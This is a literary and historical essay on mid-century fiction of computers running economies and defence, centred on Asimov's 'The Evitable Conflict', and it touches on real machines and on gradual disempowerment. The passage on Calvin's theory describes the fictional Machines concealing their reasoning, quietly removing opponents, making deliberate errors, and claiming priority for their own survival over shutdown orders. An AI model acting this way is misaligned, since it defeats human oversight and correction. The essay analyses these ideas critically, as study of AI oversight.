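# Mid-century fiction of computers running economies and defense

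## The stories and the computers of their time

Between the late 1940s and 1970, several writers imagined computers that run an economy or command a nuclear arsenal. In these stories, people build a computer to solve a real problem, and it succeeds. They then discover that they can no longer tell whether its decisions are right, or can no longer refuse them. Three works contain most of these ideas: a short story by Isaac Asimov, a satirical novel by Kurt Vonnegut, and a thriller by D. F. Jones that became a film.

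Asimov, an American writer best known for his robot stories, published "The Evitable Conflict" in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950 and included it in his collection *I, Robot* the same year. In the story, set in 2052, four computers called the Machines direct the world economy, one for each region of the Earth. The head of the world government notices small errors in their work and tries to find the cause.

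Scribner's published *Player Piano*, Vonnegut's first novel, in August 1952. In the book, a computer named EPICAC XIV sets production, prices and manpower for a United States in which machines have taken over most jobs. Paul Proteus, a factory manager who has done well under this system, comes to doubt it and drifts into a revolt. Few people read the book at first. Morse, in *Sensational Implications*, quotes a count that puts sales at under a third of the first 7,600 copies, while a 1954 paperback, retitled *Utopia 14*, went out in more than 248,000 copies.

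Jones, a British novelist, published *Colossus* in 1966. In the novel, the United States gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear defenses. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two machines form an alliance against the governments that built them. Joseph Sargent directed the film adaptation, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, for Universal from a script by James Bridges. It reached American cinemas in 1970, though the film's entry in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* dates it to 1969.

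### Four ways to check a machine

People who depend on a machine can check it in roughly four ways. Suppose a bank uses a program to decide who gets a loan.

- Inspection means examining how the machine works inside. The bank's auditors read the program and find out whether, say, an applicant's address counts against her.
- Explanation means asking the machine for the reasons behind a decision. The applicant asks why the program turned her down, and it answers that her income is too low for the sum.
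- An outcome check compares the machine's answers with results or with an independent test. The bank counts how many borrowers repaid, or gives the same applications to experienced loan officers and compares.
- An override means refusing the machine's decision, changing it, or switching the machine off. A branch manager grants the loan anyway.

All four checks have gaps, even in a bank. Inspection needs someone who can read the program. An explanation can sound reasonable and still leave out what drove the decision, and only another check will reveal that. The outcome check covers only the loans the bank made, since nobody learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. A manager can override the program sensibly only if one of the other checks gives her reason to think it is wrong. We can therefore ask which check each story removes, and how.

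The same question arises with gradual disempowerment, a term that Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper. It means that people lose influence over economies, states and cultures in small steps, as AI replaces the people those systems relied on. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to take some account of what they want, and so does a firm that needs workers. If machines do the work, that need shrinks, and people's influence can shrink with it, possibly without any single moment when someone could have stopped it. This can happen even though each machine does exactly what its owner asked.

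### What the real computers did

The computers that Asimov, Vonnegut and Jones could read about in the newspapers decided very little. ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, did arithmetic for the Army. Crews could not use new artillery without firing tables, the lists of figures they need to aim a gun. When the War Department (1946) announced ENIAC, it said that completing these tables took about 200 trained people as well as mechanical calculators. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania began ENIAC in July 1943 and finished it in the fall of 1945. It weighed 30 tons, contained close to 18,000 vacuum tubes and could do 5,000 additions a second. At its first public demonstration, in February 1946, ENIAC computed the path of a shell in less time than the shell would take to reach its target, according to Time's *Eniac*.

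People did everything else. According to a companion press release, the War Department's *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946), a scientist wrote equations for the problem and broke them down into a sequence of additions, multiplications and so on. Then someone set the switches and connected the units to carry out that sequence. The closest ENIAC came to a decision was testing which of two numbers was larger and following one of two courses of calculation based on the result, but a person had laid out both courses beforehand. The first problem took two weeks, of which two hours were electronic computing. People spent the rest reviewing the results and handling the details of operation.

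The War Department said that ENIAC did not replace original human thinking, but it also called the machine a "mathematical robot", and *Time* called it a "mechanical brain". Those descriptions were probably more useful to a novelist than the disclaimer. Morse identifies ENIAC as Vonnegut's model for EPICAC.

ENIAC's inventors, John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert, went on to design UNIVAC, a computer for civilian work. The Census Bureau dedicated its first one in June 1951 and used it for high-speed counting. The Bureau's *UNIVAC I* lists its jobs as tabulating part of the 1950 population census and all of the 1954 economic census, and doing the weighting and sampling for monthly surveys.

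On election night in 1952, UNIVAC produced a forecast that people did not want to believe. The CBS television network had arranged to use the computer's forecasts, and most observers expected a close race between Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson. With just over 3 million votes counted, UNIVAC put the odds at 100 to 1 in favor of Eisenhower (WRVO, 2012). Eisenhower won easily. The UNIVAC team had been so surprised by the forecast that it delayed sending it to CBS, according to the University of Maryland's *The Dawn of Election Night Computer Forecasting*.

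The team used its override, and the outcome check showed that the computer had been right. The episode was minor, and the early returns pointed to a landslide even without a computer. Still, it suggests one way that authority might pass to a machine without anyone deciding to hand it over. An operator who has overruled a correct answer in front of a national audience will probably hesitate to overrule the machine again.

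SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, came much closer to the computers of fiction. The Air Force commissioned this air-defense network after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Radars sent their readings over telephone lines to a direction center, where a computer combined them into tracks of aircraft, displayed the tracks to the crew and calculated courses for interceptors. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which designed the system, dates the first working center to July 1958 and full deployment to 1963, with 24 direction centers and hundreds of radars. Paul Edwards, a historian of Cold War computing who spoke at the event on which the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998) is based, put the cost at between four and twelve billion dollars of the time.

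The word "semi-automatic" was accurate. More than a hundred officers and airmen worked in each center, and according to *Sage*, by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, who helped design the system, these operators made "tactical judgments such as aircraft identification or weapons deployment and commitment". In an Air Force publicity film, operators determine that a track is hostile, an officer called a Weapons Director decides to send interceptors, and only then does the computer guide the jets by signals sent directly to them, with another officer supervising. The computer could also reject an operator's action, though his superiors kept the override. When it did, a small screen on the console could show him why, which gave SAGE operators in the late 1950s a crude form of explanation.

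No Soviet bombers came, so SAGE was never tested against a real attack, and its builders had only exercises to judge it by. Edwards told the Computer Museum History Center audience that many of these tests were fudged, that an enemy could easily have jammed the system, and that it probably would not have worked. This is one historian's judgment, but any machine built to fight a war that nobody wants to start will lack the record of real results that a loan program builds up in a few years.

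### Why people might hand over decisions

Real computers decided little, but readers found it believable that one might run the economy or the missiles, partly because of wartime planning. The U.S. Air Force's *Analysts recall pioneering scientist* traces the service's postwar work on computing to the trouble planners had deploying large numbers of men and aircraft in the Second World War. The parts of such a plan depend on each other. More bombers in June require more trained crews in May, and more instructors, fuel and spare parts before that. Planners with desk calculators didn't have time to redo all the calculations when a plan changed late.

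In 1947 the Air Force set up a group, later named Project SCOOP, to mechanize this work. Its chief mathematician, George Dantzig, wrote the planning problem in a form now known as linear programming. The list x holds the quantities to choose, such as how many crews to train each month. The table A records how much of each resource every activity uses, b how much of each resource is available, and c how much each activity is worth. The task is to find an x with no negative entries that makes c·x as large as possible while keeping Ax ≤ b. Dantzig's simplex method starts at one corner of the region of permitted plans and moves to a neighboring corner that is better, or at least no worse, until no move brings an improvement.

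According to INFORMS's *Air Force Salutes Project SCOOP* (2007), a computer in 1951 needed 18 hours to solve a deployment problem with 48 equations and 71 variables. The UNIVAC that the Air Force accepted in the Pentagon basement in June 1952, less than two months before *Player Piano* came out, could handle 250 equations and 500 variables, far fewer than a national economy would require. Project SCOOP also worked with much larger models, of about 25,000 activities over 36 periods, but these involved no optimization because once the planners had fixed a starting quantity, the rest followed by arithmetic.

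Even in the smaller problems, people supplied c, which set the plan's goal, and the machine found the best way to reach it. The method works the same way whether A describes an air force or a country, so it is easy to imagine going from one to the other. It is also easy to see how the people in charge might lose control of such a plan. An officer could check that a plan of 500 quantities stayed within its limits by putting the numbers back into the equations, though this was tedious. It was much harder to determine whether the equations described the Air Force accurately.

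Speed was the other part of the answer. Before SAGE, the Air Force asked civilians in the Ground Observer Corps to watch the sky with binoculars. At its peak the corps had 305,000 volunteers at 8,000 posts. Edwards described its reports as nearly worthless because volunteers mistook birds and airliners for Soviet bombers, and real bombers would have arrived before an air base could verify a sighting. The Cold War also required an around-the-clock watch for years, a job better suited to a machine than to people, provided the machine's vacuum tubes kept working.

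Need only partly explains why computers were given such work. Whirlwind, the MIT computer from which SAGE grew, began as the controller for a flight simulator, and its designer, Jay Forrester, was looking for a new sponsor when the Soviet test made air defense urgent. Many senior Air Force officers resisted the project. Volmar (2019) goes further in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, arguing that nuclear command grew out of a series of decisions in which solutions and problems had arisen separately and met more or less by chance. If that is right, a society may hand work to a computer partly because one is available and its makers are persuasive, whether or not the work requires it.

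Missiles made the argument from speed much stronger. A line of radars in the far north gave enough warning of bombers for the White House to have time to think. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) uses declassified papers to show that the radars of the early 1960s gave at most fifteen minutes' warning of missiles. In that time officials had to judge whether the warning was real, reach the president, get a decision and pass it to the missile crews, or risk losing the missiles on the ground. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, assured a senator in November 1961 that fifteen minutes was enough, but Burr doubts that the missiles of that year could have met that schedule.

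Missiles also removed an override that bombers had allowed. Under a procedure President Eisenhower approved in 1958, bombers could take off on a warning, circle at agreed points near the Arctic and return if the warning proved false. Because missiles could not be recalled, the planning board of the National Security Council doubted in July 1960 that the United States should ever fire them on a system's warning alone. It wanted a network of sensors that would report actual nuclear explosions, which would mean waiting for bombs to go off before firing.

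Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that on October 5, 1960, the new warning radar in Greenland reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. According to the National Security Archive, the radar had picked up echoes from the moon. That same year, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in print that a fast machine might act before its operators understood what it was doing.

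Another option, though an expensive one, was to build missiles that could survive a first strike, so that nobody had to decide in fifteen minutes. According to a witness whom Burr cites, when a general praised a new satellite because it would allow launch on warning, McNamara replied furiously that the country would never do that while he and Kennedy were in office, "even if that required a force of 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs".

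## Why no one can check the Machines in Asimov's story

In Asimov's *I, Robot*, people handed the economy to computers to avoid a nuclear war. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, explains this to Susan Calvin, who studies robot behavior for the manufacturer, U. S. Robots. Byerley says that people in every age fought over a question that seemed to allow no compromise, such as whether Europe would be Catholic or Protestant. In the twentieth century they fought over economic systems, and by then people had atomic weapons. Robots and space travel made that quarrel pointless, but a world economy full of robots was likely to develop its own problems, so people built the Machines to manage it.

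The Machines cannot enforce their decisions. People follow them because doing so has worked, and it hardly matters any more who owns a factory, since any owner would run it as the Machines direct. Their authority depends on results, so Byerley takes some very small errors seriously.

### The errors

Byerley lists four errors. World Steel has produced 20,000 long tons too much. The Mexican Canal is two months behind schedule. The mercury mines at Almaden, in Spain, have fallen short since the spring, and a plant at Tientsin, in China, that grows yeast for food has laid off workers. None of this does much harm. The surplus steel would cover a few days of world demand at most, and the Tientsin workers can find jobs elsewhere. But people built the Machines to prevent such errors. Byerley thinks that if the public loses faith in them and the regions go back to fighting over resources, the result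 could be the final war.

He tours the four regions. In the East, he learns that Rama Vrasayana lost his iodine plant when a more efficient one opened in the same city. The Machine is supposed to prevent that kind of overlap, yet it never warned him to modernize or merge. In Mexico, a cave-in caused the delay, and officials blamed the engineer in charge, Francisco Villafranca.

### Inspection and explanation

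Before the tour, Byerley had gone to Vincent Silver, the director of research at U. S. Robots. Silver accepted the facts but denied that any fault in the Machines had caused them. He said that the Machines correct themselves and that an error in their circuits would violate the laws of nature. When Byerley asked him to have his staff check anyway, Silver answered that no human could.

No one can check the Machines because of how the company designed them. A team of mathematicians spent several years designing an artificial brain that could do calculations like their own. They used it to design a more complicated brain, used that one to design the next, and so on. The Machines came from the tenth step, so people worked out only the first design by themselves.

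Earlier in the same book, people can still check robots. As a student, Calvin learns to design robot brains on paper and predict accurately how they will respond. The family that owns Robbie, a robot nursemaid made in 1996, has an engineer from U. S. Robots overhaul him twice a year. By 2052, Calvin says that perhaps all roboticists should die, since they no longer understand what they create.

Even a small chance of error at each of the ten steps adds up. Suppose each step has a 1 percent chance of introducing a flaw that never gets fixed. The chance that the Machines contain at least one is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. At 5 percent a step, it is about 40 percent. These rates are invented, and a cleverer brain might well catch its predecessor's mistakes, but it might also inherit a flaw it cannot recognize and pass it on.

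Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats the stories as thought experiments in engineering. He argues that an engineer, unlike a novelist, can't just declare that every robot has the First Law built in, and would need some way to audit each one for it. The audit gets harder when robots design and manufacture other robots, which has become a practical worry now that companies use AI to help build AI.

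With inspection ruled out, Byerley secretly asked the Machine. He gave it the original data for the steel decision, its own answer and what had happened since, and asked it to explain the difference. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

Silver can think of two interpretations. The Machine may not have had enough data for a definite answer, which even he considers unlikely. Or the First Law may have stopped it from admitting that it could answer, because the data implied that the Machine could harm a human being. Calvin later proposes that the Machine has an explanation and is withholding it for people's own good. Her reading is a slight stretch, since the reply would ordinarily mean that no explanation exists. The reply is compatible with all three interpretations. Byerley would have to know more about how the Machine works to choose among them, which is what he asked his question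 to find out.

The refusal is unusual for Asimov's robots. In most of *I, Robot*, a robot behaves strangely and a human works out why. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) uses "Asimov explanation" to mean a story about a machine's reasoning that accounts for its decision, much as a person might explain her own actions. It argues that Asimov's fiction helped persuade people that intelligent machines can be explained this way, and that proposals to regulate AI by demanding such explanations grew out of that belief. If so, the proposals owe little to the book's last story, in which the Machine gives no explanation and Calvin, who supplies one, admits that she is guessing.

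A fuller answer would have helped Byerley only if he could verify some of it. If the Machine had replied that World Steel's customers had overstated their orders, he could have sent someone to check the order books.

### Checking the data

Byerley then reasons that if the Machines cannot be in error, someone must be giving them false data. Hiram Mackenzie, who heads the Northern Region and knows robotics, tells him that this cannot happen either. People and instruments screen the data beforehand, and the Machine compares each new item with all the data it already holds. If someone enters 57 degrees Fahrenheit as the average July temperature in Iowa, the Machine will not give an answer, because years of other data make that figure almost impossible. A false figure could get through only as part of a set of false figures that agreed with one another, which Mackenzie thinks is almost beyond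 human ability to construct.

This test works well against clumsy lies. But Mackenzie also says that consistency with other data is "our only criterion of right and wrong", for people and for the Machine, and data can be consistent without being true. Suppose every thermometer in Iowa came from the same factory and read two degrees high. The readings would agree year after year, and the Machine would accept them, though no one had meant to deceive it. An accurate thermometer installed later would look wrong because its readings would differ from the rest.

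The test can also reject a correct figure. If volcanic ash really chilled Iowa to 57 degrees one July, the Machine would reject the measurement in the year farmers most needed a new plan. Mackenzie finds it reassuring that the Machine's experience grows by the second, because this makes it harder to introduce false data, but it also makes old mistakes harder to correct.

After the cave-in, officials used the Machine itself to check Villafranca's work. They ran his data through it again and got different answers from the ones he had used. They concluded that he had miscalculated, perhaps by ignoring the effect of heavy rain on the sides of the cut. Villafranca protested that the Machine had given a different answer the first time and that he had followed it faithfully. A dated copy of the first answer, kept in someone else's files, could have settled the matter. Lincoln Ngoma, who heads the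 Tropic Region, does not mention such a copy, and he cannot find his papers on the canal.

*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, describes a larger version of the same difficulty. In one of its scenarios, fully automated companies trade mainly with one another. They leave few records that a person can easily read, so auditors learn little about how the companies make so much so cheaply.

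Comparing the four regional Machines can't show which one first made an error, because each takes the results of the other three as part of its data and assumes that they are right. An error in one therefore spreads to the rest. Byerley finds that all four are giving imperfect results, which doesn't surprise Calvin.

Agreement among the four Machines is also weak evidence that they are right. Suppose each Machine gets a certain kind of question wrong one time in a hundred. If the four worked independently, all of them would be wrong at once about one time in a hundred million. But if three of them built on the fourth's answer, all four would be wrong about one time in a hundred.

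Byerley could restore some of the lost independence by cutting one Machine off from the others, giving it the raw figures from another region, and having it redo that region's plan. He never tries this, and it would have limits, because all the Machines come from the same ten steps of design and may share flaws.

### What the waste figures can show

The remaining check is to look at outcomes, and Byerley has some numbers for the Eastern Region. Ching Hso-lin, who heads the region, says that waste, meaning mismatches between what the region produced and what people wanted, came to less than a tenth of one percent of total turnover in the past year. Byerley recalls that the figure was nearer a thousandth of one percent in the Machine's first years. Ching answers that the region has since used the Machine to expand its yeast industry twentyfold, and that more complications should be expected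 to bring more imperfections.

An auditor would start with the rate of waste, which has risen by as much as a hundred times. If turnover grew as fast as the yeast industry, the amount wasted has risen by as much as two thousand times. A region that once wasted 1,000 tons out of 100 million would now waste up to 2 million tons out of 2 billion. Yet more than 99.9 percent of the region's output still matches demand, a result that any human planner would envy. Both descriptions are fair, but the auditor could not tell from either whether the Machine is working properly.

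Ching could be right. If the expansion meant twenty times as many products, each could interfere with twenty times as many others. A twentyfold rise in the rate of waste would then be no surprise, and a hundredfold rise is conceivable if the worst trouble comes from three or more products at once. But Ching could have explained almost any figure this way, even waste of one percent. He mentions no prior estimate of how much waste the expansion should cause.

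More detailed figures would help show whether complexity is the cause. If it is, waste should have risen gradually over the decade as the industry grew, and it should be worst among the newest strains of yeast. A sudden jump in the past year would suggest some other cause. The canal was on schedule six months before Byerley's visit, which may point to a recent change. The auditor would also like to compare the Machines with a part of the economy that people still plan themselves, but she would have trouble finding one by 2052.

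Byerley looks for a pattern and thinks he has found one in the Society for Humanity, a mainly Northern group that wants to get rid of the Machines. Its members include five directors of World Steel, at least one man at the company that mined mercury at Almaden, Villafranca, and Vrasayana. He concludes that these members are ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them.

Byerley's evidence against the Society for Humanity is weaker than he thinks. The Society's members include factory heads and directors of industries, so an investigator would probably find one connected to almost any large industrial failure. Byerley does not count the members whose businesses did well, or the failures in which no member took part. Without those numbers, he cannot say whether members fail more often than other executives.

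Calvin accepts the pattern but attributes it to the Machines quietly removing their opponents from positions of power. In Clarke's reading, the Machines practice "artificial stupidity", making deliberate mistakes so that people will believe robots are fallible and humans still have a role. The story offers little support for that motive, but a waste figure of a tenth of one percent would fit it as well as it fits Calvin's explanation.

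The figure also omits some of the Machines' effects on people. Vrasayana lost his business and took a job in the new plant with less pay and responsibility. His workers found other employment, and the old plant became, in Ching's words, "something or other". None of this need count as waste as long as the region gets its iodine, so the rate could stay close to zero even if the Machines changed who ran every factory in the East.

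### What the Machines do not know

Mackenzie warns Byerley against assuming that the Machine knows everything, using the cotton trade as his example. An experienced buyer pulls a tuft from a random bale, looks at it, teases it apart, perhaps listens for a crackle, and touches it with his tongue. He then puts the cotton into one of about a dozen classes, and the price and the blending depend on his decision. He can't explain how he does it. Chemists can name some of the things he probably notices, such as the length and slickness of the threads, but they don't know how much each one counts or whether the list is complete. So no one has the data to give the Machine, and it cannot yet replace the buyers. Mackenzie says there are innumerable cases like this.

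The economist Friedrich Hayek raised a similar objection to central planning. According to the Prindle Institute (2018), he argued that market prices communicate local and tacit knowledge that no central agency could collect. The Institute gives the example of an Idaho farmer who knows that the ground will be wet this week and that his tractor has a loose wheel. It adds that people now produce much of this knowledge by using their phones. That may answer the objection in the farmer's case, since he could type in what he knows, but the cotton buyer's case is harder because he cannot put his knowledge into words.

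Mackenzie assumes that a machine can use only what someone can state. Programs that learn from examples have since removed that limit. Such a program can take measurements from thousands of tufts, along with the grades buyers gave them, and find a rule that no buyer could have written down. An inspector might find that rule as hard to understand as the buyer's own judgment.

The example damages the Machines' reputation more than Mackenzie seems to notice. A Machine with perfect circuits and accurate data can still give a wrong answer if something important is missing from the data. Ngoma jokes about a project somewhere in Mexico that ran short of workers because too few women lived nearby, and nobody had thought to give the Machine any data about sex. Byerley considers faulty Machines, false data and disobedience as possible causes of the errors, but not missing data, although two of his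 four officials have just told him about it.

The cotton trade also suggests when it is reasonable to trust a judgment that nobody can inspect. No one can inspect a buyer's reasoning, but a second buyer can grade the same bale independently, and the mill soon finds out how the cotton spins. After a few hundred bales, the trade knows which buyers are good. *Machines Bureaucracies and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, observes that people widely accept opacity and unpredictability in stock markets, and it distinguishes settings where opacity is completely acceptable from those where it is not. The Machines seem to belong near the unacceptable end, because the world has one economy that follows one plan at a time, and nobody learns how the rejected plans would have turned out.

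### How far each region depends on its Machine

The remaining check is the override, but refusing the Machine is much harder in some regions than in others. Ching could hardly do it, because he would have no plan to put in place of the Machine's. He has 1.7 billion people to feed, largely on yeast, and more than 2,000 strains in production. Some strains can no longer live on a simple diet of salts and sugar, and one needs seventeen different amino acids. New strains arrive every month, and tastes change. The Machine has to predict all of this, and Ching calls his own job largely a sinecure.

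Ngoma's region, the Tropics, has 500 million people, plenty of new land, and untouched coal and oil. He calls the Machine a convenience and says the region could manage without it, though perhaps more slowly. He may be right, but this independence has made no visible difference to how he uses the Machine. He says his people feed it data, take its results and follow them. When his chief engineer on the canal disagreed with its results, Ngoma trusted the Machine.

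Europe, with a shrinking population of 300 million, depends on the Northern Region as well as on its Machine. Madame Szegeczowska, its head, says the Machine can only tell Europe to do what is best for it, which is to be an economic appendage of the North. She finds this restful after Europe's seven thousand years of war. She suspects that the Northern company that owns the Almaden mines never consulted the Machine, but admits she has no evidence. She is comforted that the company is selling the mines to Spaniards, who she believes will follow the Machine more reliably.

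Mackenzie, whose region has 800 million people and the strongest economy, comes closest to being able to check the Machines. He sees the Machine as a tool that takes over calculation and leaves people to discover new data and ask the right questions. He suspects that the errors come from a shortage of people who can do that. But his expertise is in what goes into the Machine, and he gives Byerley no independent reason to think that its design is sound.

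Each official therefore has a believable local explanation for the local trouble, and none of these explanations gives anyone a reason to examine the Machine. Byerley, who has heard all four, complains that the officials all play the problem down.

### From "too complex to inspect" to "cannot be in error"

Back in New York, Byerley sums up what he has learned. Silver has told him that the Machines cannot be out of order, "and I must believe him". Mackenzie has told him that nobody can feed them false data, and he must believe that too. Having ruled out two causes on other people's word, he settles on disobedience, the only one left. Calvin rejects his conclusion but accepts both premises, so her theory that the Machines intended every error also depends on Silver's assurance.

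It is hard to see how Silver could know what he claims, since he has said that no human can check the Machines. His confidence could rest on a mathematical proof or on a long record of good results. People can sometimes prove that a method always works without following every calculation. In the first story of *I, Robot*, Robbie's owner says that a robot would stop working long before it could lose the First Law, and he calls the alternative a mathematical impossibility. If U. S. Robots had proved this for the first brain, and that each brain must pass the law on to the next, Silver could reasonably skip the inspection, but he mentions no such proof. The record of good results is getting worse in the East.

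Even if Silver is right about the circuits, he has ruled out only one kind of error. A self-correcting circuit can cope with a sticking relay and ensure that the Machine carries out the calculation in its design. It doesn't help if the ninth brain designed the wrong calculation, or if the Machine's definition of harm differs from people's. The First Law is also less fixed than Silver's argument requires. Clarke discusses an earlier story in which officials obtain robots with a weakened version that forbids them to injure anyone but doesn't require them to prevent injury.

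Silver and Calvin both work for the company that built the Machines. Nothing in the story suggests that either of them is lying, but Byerley has nobody else to ask, since the only experts on the Machines are the people who make them. Calvin also tells the book's narrator that she thinks Byerley was a robot, though he had his body destroyed at death so that no one could prove it. If she is right, the one official who investigates the Machines is bound by the same First Law as they are.

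Real institutions have reasoned as Byerley does. In 1999 the British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, already knew that Horizon could show losses that had never occurred. Postmasters complained almost at once, but the Post Office kept insisting that the data was reliable. Until 2013 it prosecuted people who worked in its branches, on the theory that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain the missing money. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held many thousands responsible for losses that were not real. Like Villafranca, these people had said that the computer was wrong, and those in charge trusted the computer instead.

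English law made this easier. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer's output in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been operating properly. Since then, courts have presumed that it was, unless there is evidence to the contrary. In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the UK Government paraphrases the rule as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise, and asks the public whether it is still fit for purpose. Mason (2025) points out in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that technologists and computer scientists have no accepted presumption that all software is reliable. A defendant can challenge the presumption only with some evidence that the software could have failed, and the organization accusing her may hold that evidence.

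Engineers at Fujitsu could inspect the Post Office's Horizon system and had found its faults. In 2019, after about 555 claimants had taken the Post Office to court, a judge accepted their main contentions about the system. The later inquiry could question the people who knew, or should have known, what was wrong. In Asimov's story, Byerley cannot hold such an inquiry because nobody at U. S. Robots can follow the design of the tenth brain.

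## How Asimov's Machines deal with disobedience

Byerley wants to outlaw the Society for Humanity at once, remove its members from every responsible post, and make applicants for executive and technical jobs swear that they do not belong to it. He admits that this would mean giving up some basic civil liberties. Susan Calvin objects that nobody can disobey the Machines in a way that changes the result, and that the Machines are already dealing with the Society.

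### Turning disobedience into data

Calvin reasons that the Machine learns what happens after it gives an instruction. If an executive departs from the instruction, his departure becomes part of the data for the next problem. In time the Machine can estimate how far he will depart and in which direction. It then adjusts its next instruction so that when he disobeys again, he follows the course the Machine had calculated.

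The story gives no figures, so this example is invented. Suppose the best output for a steel plant is 100,000 tons a month, and its manager always cuts the Machine's order by 10 percent. In the first month the Machine orders 100,000 tons and gets 90,000. It then divides 100,000 by 0.9 and orders 111,111, so that the order will come to 100,000 after the cut. The manager cuts 10 percent again, believes he has defied the Machine, and produces 100,000 tons.

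The manager still has an override because he can refuse the order, but using it doesn't change the outcome. The order also no longer reliably shows what the Machine thinks best. If the manager retires and an obedient successor takes over without the Machine's knowledge, the plant will make 11,111 tons too many. World Steel's surplus of 20,000 tons could have arisen this way if a few stubborn managers had started obeying orders.

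If the manager instead tosses a coin each month and cuts the order by either nothing or 20 percent, his average cut is still 10 percent, so the Machine still orders 111,111 tons. The plant then makes either 111,111 tons or 88,889. A different order would not solve this, because the two possible outputs always differ by a fifth of whatever the Machine orders. Over many months the average is 100,000 tons, which may be good enough for steel, since a warehouse can carry one month's surplus into the next, but does not help a canal engineer, who digs each stretch only once. Over a year, the steel total would typically miss 1.2 million tons by about 38,000, or 3 percent.

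A manager with his own target would cause more trouble. Suppose he has decided to make 90,000 tons whatever the Machine orders. When the Machine orders 100,000, he seems to cut by 10 percent, so it raises the next order to 111,111. He makes 90,000 again, which now looks like a cut of 19 percent, and the next order is 123,457. If the Machine kept this up, its order would pass 280,000 tons in the eleventh month, and the plant would still be making 90,000.

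A sensible Machine would stop relying on a disobedient manager and have another plant make the missing 10,000 tons. This is probably the better version of Calvin's idea, because the Machines direct the whole economy and can work around one man. It works only while most other managers remain obedient, or at least predictable.

The correction also works best on people who don't know about it. Asimov built the same condition into psychohistory, the science of prediction in his Foundation novels. *Isaac Asimov's Critique of Algorithmic Thinking* (Social Science Space, 2025) explains that psychohistory applies only to populations that are large enough for statistics and unaware of the analysis. Its predictions collapse when a mutant conqueror called the Mule appears, because he could not have been predicted by the model. Calvin thinks the Machines can go further and predict a single executive's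 disobedience exactly.

Calvin's argument depends on that exactness, because she holds that the Machines have already allowed for disobedience and that any remaining errors must be intentional. But the errors are very small, and waste in the East is under a tenth of one percent of turnover. If the manager in the example cuts by 10.1 percent when the Machine expects 10, his plant falls 111 tons short, which is slightly more than a tenth of one percent. Small mistakes in predicting people's behavior could therefore produce errors of about the size Calvin considers deliberate.

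### From protecting a person to protecting humanity

Calvin's second argument begins with the First Law, which the Machines must obey because they are robots. Since they work for everyone rather than a single owner, she says, the law becomes "No Machine may harm humanity", with the same ban on allowing harm through inaction. Byerley agrees that economic dislocation harms humanity most and, reluctantly, that its most likely future cause is the destruction of the Machines. Calvin concludes that the Machines must put their own survival first, for people's sake. Since the Society for Humanity threatens them, they quietly move its members out of positions where they could do damage.

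This reverses the usual order of Asimov's laws. As Clarke sets them out, a robot must first avoid harm to human beings, then obey orders, and protect itself only when that conflicts with neither duty. A robot would apparently have to let people dismantle it if they told it to, though Clarke notes that several stories make an exception when obeying would harm someone. By Calvin's reasoning, this exception covers every attempt to get rid of the Machines. Protecting them falls under the First Law, so it takes priority over obeying an order to shut down, which falls under the Second Law. Nobody in the story gives that order, but if Calvin is right, the Machines would have to refuse it even from the World Co-ordinator.

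The extended law also lets a Machine harm a human being, though Calvin says it can do so only minimally and only to save a greater number. Robots elsewhere in *I, Robot* already make similar trades. Clarke gives the example of Robbie, who knocks the breath out of the girl he looks after while snatching her from the path of a tractor. But Robbie hurts and saves the same child, who would presumably agree to the trade. The Machines harm Vrasayana, an iodine manufacturer, to benefit other people, and no one asks him. In a passage Clarke quotes from another of the stories, a robot may not harm a human being whether "variety skunk or variety angel", which seems to leave little room for sacrificing Vrasayana.

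Even if Byerley is right to agree that losing the Machines would be a disaster, they could also serve the extended law by making their loss less disastrous, so they wouldn't necessarily have to protect themselves. They could train human planners, or help each region keep a simpler plan that people could run by hand. People could then override the Machines with less harm. Calvin never considers this. On her reasoning, the Machines' claim to protection grows as people become more dependent on them, so it is strongest in the East and weakest in the Tropics.

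### The members who lost their positions

Calvin applies her theory to the four cases in which Byerley found members of the Society. Vrasayana's case fits the theory best. He lost his iodine plant but can still earn a living, and Calvin says he can do no harm in his new job.

Villafranca's case is harder to reconcile with the Machines doing minimal harm. If Calvin is right, Villafranca told the truth when he said the Machine's first answer had been different, and the Machine gave him figures that would bring down the side of the canal. Ngoma remembers that nobody died, but a Machine that arranged a cave-in would need to know when the rain would come and who would be working below.

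Calvin's first argument suggests a more innocent explanation, though she doesn't draw it. Suppose Villafranca usually made his slopes gentler than the Machine specified. The Machine would have learned this and given him figures that were too steep, to compensate. If for once he followed them faithfully, as he said he did, the slopes would have been too steep to survive heavy rain. When officials later reran his data without accounting for his habits, they would have received different answers. This explains everything Villafranca said without requiring a plan to get rid of him.

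Byerley knows for certain of only one member of the Society for Humanity at Consolidated Cinnabar, the company that is selling the Almaden mines, though investigators are still going through the books and may find more. If the Machines wanted to remove this man, they took mines away from a whole company to do it.

Calvin says that the five directors of World Steel are losing control of the industry, "or will", but nobody has removed them yet, so part of the evidence for her theory is a prediction.

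Calvin doesn't explain the layoffs at Tientsin, which neither she nor Byerley connects with the Society. Vrasayana was not on Byerley's first list, and Ching mentioned him only during the tour. So Calvin's theory accounts for three of the four original errors, plus one that Byerley came across while looking for a cause. But if something ordinary closed the vats at Tientsin, it's possible that the other errors had ordinary causes too.

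### What evidence would settle it

Byerley objects that Calvin doesn't know any of this. She has already conceded that it is a guess, but one based on a lifetime's experience with robots. Her main evidence is the Machine's refusal to explain the steel decision.

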